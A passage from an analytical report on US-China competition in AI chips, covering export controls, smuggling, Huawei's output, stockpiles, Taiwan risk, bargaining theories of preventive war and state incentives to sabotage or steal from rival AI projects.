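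The rule's legal basis may be a bigger weakness. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control the renting of chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. BIS now treats a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a "transfer" of the chips, which existing law covers. WilmerHale doubts that this interpretation gives BIS authority for every part of the rule.

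The administration is also divided. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, though BIS normally drafts chip rules itself. McGuire, who once worked on these issues at the State Department, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had resisted the rule to the end. BIS will handle the licence applications case by case, so the rule could amount to a near-total ban or little more than extra paperwork.

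### The effect compared with having no controls

Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of how many chips China would have bought without export controls. China provided about 13 percent of the company's revenue around the time of the H200 decision, according to Tech Times, even though Chinese companies could legally buy only weakened chips. If they had bought the same share of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, they would have had 2.6 million. They might well have bought more, since about half of the world's AI developers are in China. At an assumed share of 20 percent, they would have had 4 million.

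| Foreign compute China could use | H100e | If it would have bought 2.6 million | If it would have bought 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 18% | 12% |
| With smuggled chips | 910,000 | 35% | 23% |
| With smuggled and rented chips | 1.94 million | 75% | 48% |

On these assumptions, the controls cut legal purchases by more than four fifths, but smuggling and renting brought Chinese developers back to between half and three quarters of the foreign compute they would have had without the controls. The remaining shortfall equals about four to nine months of growth at recent rates. Chips made in China filled part of it, so the overall effect was probably smaller.

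The same figures suggest that renting mattered more than any other gap in the controls. If the new rule ended all renting and nothing replaced it, Chinese developers would have between a quarter and a third of the foreign compute they might otherwise have had. Some of the demand would probably move to smuggling, as it did, in ChinaTalk's view, after the H20 ban.

Supporters of controls can reply that the leaks are a reason to write better rules. BIS eventually closed each of the big gaps, but it took a year to stop exports of the A800 and H800, another 18 months to stop the H20, and four years to restrict renting. Four years is about as long as a leading chip stays in use for training frontier models.

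Supporters of the controls also have a strong argument, regardless of how many chips are smuggled, that Huawei cannot replace Western suppliers. Chinese developers still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, and Epoch AI expects this to last for at least the next few years. People would not take the legal risks of smuggling if Huawei could supply equally good chips in the same numbers. Epoch AI finds that the controls on chip-making tools and memory limit Huawei's most important means of catching up with Nvidia. These controls have also been harder to get around than the controls on finished chips.

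### Whether controls help Chinese chipmakers

The main argument against controls is that they give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this case for years, saying that American companies should compete in China so that American technology would become the global standard.

Sales figures seem to support him. The research firm TrendForce expects the foreign share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, with Chinese suppliers taking the rest, according to The Korea Times. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that the 2022 controls may have surprised Beijing, but that China has since made real progress in building its own supply chain. He thinks Beijing now complains less about the controls because it has grown more confident.

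Chinese chipmakers can hold a large share of a restricted market and still supply little compute, because their share rises when foreign chips become harder to buy, even if their own output does not grow. Extra customers also do not help Huawei much while it lacks the memory to build more good chips. The controls on finished chips increase demand for Chinese products, while the controls on memory and tools limit how far Chinese firms can meet it. If Washington relaxed only the controls on memory and tools, Chinese firms would keep the extra demand and could make more chips to meet it.

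It is also unclear whether selling more American chips would keep China dependent on them. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 to China again in 2025, Beijing told companies not to buy it. By then the Chinese government evidently wanted its own chip industry whatever the Americans offered, although the earlier controls may be why.

The argument about substitution is strongest for software. A developer that cannot get Nvidia chips has to write and debug programs for Huawei's, and later users benefit from that work even if Nvidia returns to the market. DeepSeek's joint work with Huawei is an early example. This effect builds slowly and chip counts do not capture it, so the controls could be widening the hardware gap now while narrowing the software gap.

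Export controls also expose the United States to retaliation. China supplies about 70 percent of American imports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, and in May 2026 its rare earth exports were still about half their level before it restricted them. After the November 2026 rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to end that month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium, so China can respond to chip controls by restricting these materials.

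## Stockpiles, home-made chips and the risk of a cut-off

China has softened the effect of export controls by storing foreign chips and parts and by making its own. Huawei relied on stored parts through 2025 and part of 2026. But a stockpile halves in value relative to the growing American stock about every nine months, and Huawei makes too few chips to replace what the controls keep out. A war over Taiwan would change this comparison, because it would stop most of the world's supply of new AI chips, including America's.

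### What a state can store

A company can stockpile finished chips, unpackaged logic dies, memory, or chipmaking machines. Finished chips are ready to install, but dies and memory are useless without each other, so a company needs both in the right proportions. Machines may be the best to stockpile, because one bought before a cut-off can keep making chips for years, as long as its owner can get spare parts.

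A government that announces a control before enforcing it gives buyers time to stock up. Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), Samsung sent 7 million stacks of HBM to China in the month between. Press reports had predicted the rule long before the announcement, and Chinese firms obtained about 13 million foreign stacks in all, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each.

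Huawei got its logic dies by deception. Epoch AI reports that it bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blames a lack of basic due diligence at TSMC. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million dies, and McGuire gives nearly the same figure. Each 910C chip needs two dies, so these would make about 1.45 million chips, close to the number the stored memory could support.

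This stockpile is large for Huawei but small by American standards. Judging by Huawei's data centre at Horinger, a 910C equals roughly three quarters of an H100e. The whole stock of dies would therefore yield at most 1.1 million H100e, or about two and a half weeks of Nvidia's expected output in 2026.

Most of the stockpile is gone. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei began 2026 with enough stockpiled memory for only 280,000 more 910C chips, and expects that memory to run out during the year. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to last nine more months at most.

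Chinese firms stocked up on chip-making tools by using gaps between allies' rules. Washington usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its tool controls because their governments have controls of their own. But Patel and colleagues found that those governments often adopt matching rules six months late or never, and that Chinese firms rush through years' worth of orders in the meantime. Huawei bought almost no such tools in 2022, but spent $7.3 billion on them in 2024 and became the world's fourth-largest customer. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected Washington to blacklist it, though Washington then left it off the list.

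Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also thought to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. More H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong. Beijing has in effect blocked H200 imports to help Chinese chipmakers, but it could let in the chips in Hong Kong if the shortage got worse. The outlook is much worse for smaller laboratories such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise money.

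### How fast a stockpile loses value

By Epoch AI's shares, China has 10 units of compute for every 72 in the United States, or about 14 percent as much. Suppose the American stock grows 2.5-fold a year and China's stands still. After t years:

China's compute relative to America's = (10 / 72) / 2.5^t

The ratio halves every nine months, falling to 5.6 percent after one year, 2.2 percent after two and 0.9 percent after three. A state that doubled its stockpile before a cut-off would therefore delay its decline by only nine months. To still be at 14 percent after two years without new supplies, it would need to start with more than six times as many chips.

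Wear makes this slightly worse. If a tenth of China's chips failed each year and China could not replace them, its stock after two years would be 1.8 percent of America's instead of 2.2 percent. That failure rate is invented, but even a high one would matter less than American growth. If the American stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, China's would still be 6 percent as large after two years.

Stored parts lose value just as finished chips do, because a die made in 2024 is a 2024 design no matter when Huawei packages it. Chipmaking machines hold their value better because they produce new chips every year.

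This loss is only relative to the leader. A working chip does as many calculations in its third year as in its first, and better algorithms get more out of each calculation. A stockpile is therefore more useful to a state that wants to keep a fixed service running, such as sorting satellite images, than to one that wants to match the best American models.

### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and 6 percent at the top of its range. Much of that still depends on foreign memory:

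| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips need foreign HBM, and only 16 percent have Chinese HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its compute output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI splits the gap into two parts:

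gap in compute = gap in usable memory × gap in compute per gigabyte of memory

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, so it has about 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory should shrink to 11 times, but its lead in computing per gigabyte should grow to 9 times. That would offset much of Huawei's gain in memory and leave Nvidia with about 100 times as much computing power.

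The 1 percent figure leaves out smuggled HBM and slower memory, so Huawei will probably do somewhat better. But smuggling alone could not close the gap. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling in ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply for 2028 would cost over $40 billion and still leave Huawei at 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei also compares better on memory speed, which matters most for running models. On that measure, it would reach 3.2 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone.

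One reason that Huawei makes so few chips is poor yield, the share of dies that work. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a factory where 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. With the same density of defects, the yield for an 800-square-millimetre AI die would be:

0.70^(800/137) ≈ 12 percent

Huawei's latest Ascend has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres, down from about 665 in the 910C. By the same formula, the smaller dies raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent but reduce computing power. CNAS estimated in September 2026 that 26 percent of SMIC's most advanced dies worked, against 90 percent at TSMC (Heffernan, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*). Memory yields are low too, with only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 usable, according to Hindustan Times.

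Poor yields result partly from the controls on tools. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print its finest layers in several passes, which is slower and leaves more room for error. Epoch AI doubts that China will make its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, thinks China still depends wholly on ASML and other foreign suppliers for the tools to make AI chips, according to World Journal's *「晶片戰爭」作者：AI供應鏈是美中下一個戰場*.

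Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only 20 percent, so most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which make failures more likely. If the plan works, the Ascend 970 will come close to matching Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 appeared.

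### More hopeful forecasts

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He had a commercial reason to say so, because Nvidia wanted permission to sell there. McGuire found that Huawei's output would fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, even on the generous assumption that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. McGuire wants to keep the export controls, but Epoch AI reached a similar result for 2026 by tracing the supply of memory.

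Patel and colleagues were more hopeful about logic dies. They expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and thought 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. They argued that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory. They may have been too optimistic, since Hindustan Times described SMIC's capacity in late 2026 as limited and slow to expand.

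They underestimated Huawei's ability to work around the memory shortage. They forecast that Chinese HBM would support 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, close to Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000. But they expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips because they thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then introduced the 950PR, which uses slower memory to process questions, a task that depends more on arithmetic, while chips with faster memory generate the answers.

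China's memory supply should grow a great deal by 2030. In a scenario that Epoch AI calls optimistic, China starts 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, up from 880,000 in 2026. That is roughly a doubling each year, about as fast as Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to grow until 2028, so Huawei would gain ground only if Nvidia slowed down. Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would still be about seven times Huawei's in 2030.

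In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. It reports a 54 percent gain in density on a 2026 phone chip made this way. But phone chips are smaller and run cooler than AI chips, and Huawei does not plan to use the method in its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser dies two years earlier.

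The bank UBS forecasts that Chinese firms could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. That could happen even if Huawei still produced only a few percent as much compute as Nvidia. Chinese officials publicly argue that American controls speed up self-reliance. But Chinese analysts privately admit that their country's AI companies would suffer badly without American chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*.

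Heffernan argues that China will make up for weaker chips with abundant electricity, but more power would not help for now. He himself estimates that at the end of 2026 Huawei's output from 2025 onwards will fill at most around 10 percent of the capacity in Chinese data centres.

### If Taiwan's chips stopped coming

The United States would lose most of its new AI chips if a blockade or war cut off Taiwan. As of January 2026, 94 percent of American imports of graphics processors came from there, according to Chmura. TSMC has one factory running in Arizona, but according to *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, it would take a long time for the site to replace Taiwan.

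A blockade might leave the factories intact, so exports could resume when it ended, but a war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry, whichever side did the damage. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China would gain little by capturing the island, because it would struggle to get TSMC's engineers to cooperate.

China would directly lose fewer new AI chips, since American rules already stop TSMC from making them for Chinese firms. But the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent also come mostly from Taiwan. Patel and colleagues add that TSMC makes phone chips for Xiaomi and Oppo, which leaves SMIC more capacity for AI chips. If TSMC stopped, SMIC would have to choose between making phone chips and making AI chips.

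Epoch AI estimates that China's economy as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed as that of the United States to disruptions in chip supply. It calculated this with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and modelled both a Taiwan shock and a wider decoupling. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, uses such tables to trace dependence on chips through several stages of production. Suppose a carmaker spends 1 percent of its revenue on chips and 10 percent on electronics, and the electronics firm spends 20 percent of its revenue on chips. The carmaker's dependence is then 1 + (10 × 0.20), or 3 percent, before counting suppliers further back. Adding up these figures across industries shows how far a shortage would spread.

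Forecasts of the economic damage from a war also suggest that China would lose more than America. Insurance Journal (2026) published estimates that China's output would fall by 11 percent in the first year and America's by 6.6 percent, though these include much besides chips. According to an old argument, China's need for Taiwanese chips acts as a "silicon shield" that protects the island. Lawfare suggests that export controls may be weakening this shield by cutting China off from the best chips. China's greater exposure implies that the shield still exists for ordinary chips, even if it has weakened for AI chips.

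American chip factories also depend on China. They buy 95 percent of their equipment and materials from companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan, but only 68 percent is made there (Liang and Wang, 2026, *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests*). More than 5 percent originates in China, which also has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires (Ruberry, 2026, *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*). A war that ended trade with China would therefore make it harder for American factories to replace Taiwan's output.

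The United States would keep the chips it already had. If supplies from Taiwan stopped at the end of 2026, and the world then had 50 million H100e (2.5 times the total a year earlier), the United States would have 36 million and China 5 million at today's shares. If the United States then added none and Huawei made 1 million a year, China would need 31 years to catch up, ignoring wear. If production instead reached the 12 to 18 million a year in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China would need two to three years from that point. The American lead would probably last into the 2030s, and longer if the war also disrupted Chinese factories.

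If the cut-off came later, the United States would have an even larger stock. Nvidia alone could ship nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, more than five times Huawei's annual output at the top of the 2030 scenario. The stock would age, since developers stop using a chip for frontier training after about four years. But for several years after losing Taiwan's chip supply, the United States could keep training and running models with far more compute than China.

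## Why a state that is behind might choose disruption

The United States would probably keep its lead in compute into the 2030s even if chips stopped coming from Taiwan, so a trailing state can't just wait for the gap to close. Its broad options are to try to catch up, steal the leader's work, align itself with a leader, pool resources with other states, bargain, withhold something the leader needs, sabotage the leader's projects, or threaten to sabotage them. Most states will combine several of these, and which ones they can manage depends largely on what they have besides chips.

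### The choices for four kinds of state

The table gives a rough judgement of what each choice offers China, Russia (as an example of a nuclear-armed third state), a middle power without nuclear weapons, and Iran.

| Choice | China | Russia | Non-nuclear middle power | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch up | Realistic in models, slow in chips | Very hard alone | Only in narrow fields | Out of reach |
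| Steal | Strong spy services | Strong spy services | Would endanger alliances | Some ability |
| Align with a leader | Is the other leader | With China | The usual choice | With China |
| Pool resources | Little need | Few partners | Promising but slow | Few partners |
| Bargain | Has much to offer | Mainly over weapons | For access | Weak position |
| Withhold | Rare earths | Some metals and fuels | Lithography, memory, sites | Passage through Hormuz |
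| Sabotage | Able, with much to lose | Able, with less to lose | Would lose access | Able in its own region |
| Threaten | Credible | Credible | Hardly credible | Credible against neighbours |

**China** has the most options. Its best models are only months behind, although Huawei makes just a few percent as much compute as Nvidia. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies make the breakthroughs, obtaining the results by espionage, and then trying to use them better than the Americans do. A Chinese government with that plan would have little reason to damage American laboratories, since they would be its main source of ideas.

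**Russia** has no maker of advanced chips and can't legally buy American ones, so it would probably have to borrow or rent compute from China and accept some dependence on Beijing. Its nuclear arsenal still protects it from invasion, and Fearon argues in the same collection that a nuclear state can also resist coercion on vital matters by raising the risk of nuclear war. Russia may therefore get more security from spending on missiles than on chips. But it also has little AI industry to lose if it sabotages the leader's and the leader retaliates in kind, an exchange Mueller compares to giving up a rook to take a queen.

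**Middle powers without nuclear weapons** mostly align with the leader because they need its chips and often its military protection. But the leader can withdraw the access it gives them, as the US government did when it cut off Australian security agencies' use of Mythos. Middle powers can reduce this risk by keeping several suppliers.

States other than the United States and China would find it hard to catch up by pooling their compute. Together they host roughly twice as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but American cloud companies own much of it, and the partners would have to agree on who pays, where the data centres go and who may use the models. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If Europe built all five with chips 2.5 times as fast as an H100, it would have the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s, less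 than OpenAI used in 2025.

Fearon's argument also suggests a more dangerous option for these states, which is to acquire nuclear weapons. More governments may want these weapons if they remain the best protection against a state with superior AI.

Iran cannot catch up, has little to offer that Washington needs, and has no legal access to American chips to lose. But it can reach targets in the Gulf, and it struck data centres there in 2026. Mueller points out that states may attack AI sites to coerce an enemy or weaken its economy in a war that began over something else, so a strike like this need not come from fear of superintelligence.

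### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a deal that both would prefer. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why leaders sometimes fail to find one. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. The trailing state would win a war with 60 percent probability, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. The trailing state can then expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 from fighting, and its rival can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32. Without a war they can divide the full 100, so any split that gives the trailing state between 48 and 68 is better for both.

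Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders might go to war. They may misjudge each other, because each side knows its own strength and resolve best and has an incentive to misrepresent them. Or they may see a deal that both prefer to war, but neither can be sure the other will keep it, since no authority enforces agreements between states. Fearon calls this second reason a commitment problem, and argues that it causes preventive war and that a rival's growing power would not be enough by itself.

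A shift in power causes most trouble when it is large and fast, as Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains. Suppose the prize now yields 100 a year for ten years. The rival's AI will cut the trailing state's chance of winning a war from 60 to 15 percent by next year. The trailing state can compare:

attack now: 0.6 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 480

wait: at most 100 this year, then 0.15 × 0.8 × 900 = 108, or 208 in all

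The trailing state could expect 108 from fighting next year, and a stronger rival would not need to concede more than that. So the trailing state attacks now, even if its rival offers it the entire prize this year. Both sides would do better to share the prize equally for ten years, which would give each 500. But once the rival had its new weapons, it could break the agreement, and the trailing state would be too weak to stop it.

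Now suppose the same fall takes nine years, at five percentage points a year. If the trailing state waits, it can get up to 100 this year and still fight next year for an expected 0.55 × 0.8 × 900 = 396. The total of 496 is slightly more than it could get by attacking now, so the rival can keep the peace by conceding enough each year. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that the risk of war depends partly on how quickly firms and armies adopt AI, which is disputed. Slow adoption would give both sides time to adjust.

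Powell finds the same mechanism in bargaining over things that affect future strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Chips affect future strength too. If Washington sold Beijing more chips to reassure it, China could use them to become stronger and then demand more.

A leader would also find it hard to prove it was keeping a promise of restraint. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note in Kreps and colleagues' collection that civilian and military AI are often almost identical. Inspectors would need to look closely at a country's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart, and those secrets might expose weaknesses a rival could exploit.

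Better information about a rival's progress would reduce misjudgement, but a trailing state might become more willing to attack if it learned that its rival really was close to a decisive advantage. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. But Powell notes that in the months before the Second World War, Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it grew surer of what he wanted.

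Powell also describes a state that attacks because guarding against a threat forever would cost more than trying to remove it. For example, if extra missiles and cyber defences cost 5 a year for 20 years, the state would spend 100, so an attack with an expected cost of 60 might look cheaper. This reasoning fits AI poorly if the leader can rebuild, because the trailing state would then have to pay for both the attack and the defences.

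### How likely RAND thinks preventive war is

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war. By contrast, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also thought a state was more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to prevent such a monopoly. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same verdict.

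Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables that RAND uses:

- what kind of shift in power the state expects;
- how well an attack or other preventive measure would work;
- how much it would cost;
- whether the state believes that conflict with its rival is inevitable, including a future in which the stronger rival makes excessive demands.

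RAND considers an attack most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The risk rises further if they expect these changes to come quickly and expect the first state with AGI to keep its advantage for a long time.

If RAND is right about monopolies, the leader may be the state most likely to start a war over AI. This may be because a state that already has AGI can see what it stands to lose, while a trailing state has to guess how close its rival is and how much the technology will be worth. The leader is also more likely to have the forces for an effective attack.

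The historical evidence is mixed. Israel, which was the stronger side, bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. Weaker states sometimes attack stronger ones out of desperation, as Japan did in 1941. Mueller thinks it plausible that Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

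RAND's low estimate is for war, and the chance of covert sabotage could be much higher. A state that thought an open strike far too dangerous might still damage a rival's project if it didn't expect to be identified.

The leader can make attacks less useful by spreading out its data centres, hardening them and keeping spare capacity, as the RAND paper recommends. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a strategy around this kind of resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prepare for any course that AGI development takes, whether or not it wins the race. Such preparation could reduce a trailing state's incentive to attack without requiring that state to trust an American promise.

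### When an attack would pay

A simple test can combine the trailing state's main considerations. Attacking is better than doing nothing if:

d × q × L > K

Here L is how much the state would lose if the leader used its AI advantage against it, q is the probability that the leader would do so, and d is the share of that risk that an attack would remove. K is how much the state would expect to lose by attacking, including losses from retaliation. The values below are illustrative, with L set at 100.

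Suppose the trailing state would suffer a loss of 100 if the leader used its advantage, and it thinks there is a 20 percent chance of that happening. An attack that removed 30 percent of the danger would prevent an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6. That would justify a covert act with an expected loss of 2, but not a missile strike with a loss of 40. If the state instead puts the chance at 80 percent, and a strike would remove 60 percent of the danger, the strike would prevent an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 48, which is enough to justify it.

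The strike may still not be the best choice. If the covert act removes 30 percent of the danger in this more frightening case, it is worth 24 and costs 2, for a net gain of 22, compared with 8 for the strike. With these figures, L would have to exceed about 158 before the strike became the better option. A fearful state may therefore try sabotage long before it considers an open attack, as long as it has covert options that work.

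Mueller notes that good defences do little to discourage an attacker who would lose little by trying, even if the attack has a tiny chance of success. Covert attacks are also harder to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish. But an attack small enough to conceal usually does less damage, so K and d tend to fall together.

An attack can also make the leader more hostile. In the first example, the trailing state faces an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Suppose a covert act removes 30 percent of the danger, but the leader discovers it and the chance that the leader will use its advantage rises from 20 to 30 percent. The expected loss is then 0.7 × 0.3 × 100 = 21, so the state is worse off than before, even if the operation cost nothing. The simple test assumes that q stays the same, so it overstates the value of attacks whenever discovery is likely.

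The size of L depends on what AGI can do. Mueller lists four capabilities that its advocates expect: military and cyber power that others can't defend against, protection against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools to manipulate a rival's political system. A state that believes in all four will expect a far larger loss than one that believes only in faster growth. A state's own nuclear weapons should reduce L if it trusts them to survive.

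If leaders treat L as unlimited, the test justifies an attack almost regardless of the harm it would cause. Fearon raises this problem in his chapter on nuclear weapons. He argues that once people assume AGI could do anything physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. Fearon therefore tries to identify limits on what AGI could do. He argues, for example, that it could not predict a random choice that a general makes in private.

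The four kinds of state also differ in what they stand to lose. China would risk losing its trade and starting a nuclear war if it openly struck American data centres. A middle power would risk losing its access to chips and its ally's military protection. Iran was already at war when it struck the Gulf, so it had already suffered much of the harm that conflict brings.

### Pressure without violence

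China's controls on rare earths have won it concessions without violence. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Some carmakers soon had to halt production. After talks in London that June, Washington lifted recent restrictions on selling chip-design software to China, and Beijing agreed to speed up its export licences.

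In October 2025 China announced much wider export controls, which would have applied even to some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States did the same with its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies.

China's leverage over rare earths has not, however, given it free access to chips. Washington kept its basic limits on the most advanced chips and extended the controls to rented chips in November 2026. Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, but Nvidia had long argued for them, so it is hard to know how much China's earlier pressure contributed. The leverage seems to have worked best against new or secondary restrictions that Washington could drop without abandoning its main policy.

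Unlike sabotage, withholding exports lets a government increase or relax the pressure as talks proceed, and it doesn't require killing anyone. But it also gives the other side a reason to find new suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China may keep much of its leverage for now, though probably not indefinitely.

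The Netherlands, by contrast, has used European lithography to support the United States. At Washington's urging, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. This restriction has had a large effect, since the lack of these machines is one cause of SMIC's poor yields.

The Netherlands would find it much harder to use ASML against the United States. Chip factories that already have EUV machines could keep running them for some time, although they would eventually need parts and service. ASML makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego, so Washington could stop it from building new machines. South Korea would have similar trouble withholding memory chips, since it relies on the United States for military protection. Both states can use their position to ask for better access to chips and models, but carrying out a threat to withhold supplies would hurt them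 badly.

### Reasons to doubt that a trailing state will attack

Leaders may not believe the danger is real. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, q × L will look small to Chinese leaders. But IAPS also expects China to watch American progress closely and thinks American laboratories are too insecure to keep their technical advances secret, so Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly if those advances started to have obvious military uses.

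According to Clark, advisers who tell government leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but could also persuade them that an attack is worthwhile. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. American leaders who say that whoever wins in AI wins everything are doing roughly the opposite. However, Mueller thinks that AI companies, which want investment, influence these beliefs more than the government does.

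A trailing state may also expect to catch up. Vaynman and Volpe, in the same collection, expect the major powers to reach important milestones in AI at nearly the same time. They add that even a state with a real lead would be too unsure how large the lead was or how long it would last to take dramatic action. The short lag of Chinese models supports their view, but the large gap in chips does not, and automated research could make the lag longer. Russia and Iran have less hope of building their own frontier models, but they can download Chinese open-weight ones, which may be good enough for many purposes.

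Many trailing states gain more from the leader's AI than they could by harming it. The United Arab Emirates expects to host one of the world's largest clusters, and an attack on the American companies that supply and use it would ruin that plan. K should therefore include the value of lost access. If a state would lose access worth 10 and suffer other losses of 2, the attack has to prevent an expected loss of more than 12 to be worthwhile.

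The leader can offer rewards instead of relying on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. Renting out chips suits this better than selling them, because the supplier can cut off access if relations break down, whereas a buyer keeps its chips. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips. This may slow China's progress, but it also leaves China with less to lose if it turns to sabotage.

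## Espionage and cyberattack against AI projects

Spies and hackers can steal a rival's AI work, spoil a project without its owners knowing why, or openly shut it down. Nearly all the publicly documented cases since 2024 are thefts. The best evidence about sabotage is older and comes from Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

### Stealing models and methods

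A thief can take a model's weights or the methods that produced it. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, make a one-terabyte file, which fits on a cheap disk. Whoever has the file can run the model without the developer's permission and train away its refusals. Stolen weights also include abilities that the developer never released, which distillation can't copy because it relies on the outputs available to customers.

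Stealing model weights would let a trailing state catch up with the leader only briefly. If the state's own models are six months behind and it learns nothing else from the weights, it will be six months behind again half a year later. It also needs chips to run the stolen model, so the theft is most useful for work that needs few copies of the model, such as searching for flaws in software.

A stolen method is useful for longer, because the thief can apply it to every later model. If chips grow 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. Suppose the leader has a secret method that doubles efficiency. Stealing it would move the trailing state forward by:

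ln(2) / ln(7.5) = 0.34 years, or about four months

Methods are also harder to guard than weights, since many employees have to know them to do their jobs.

### Known thefts and attempts

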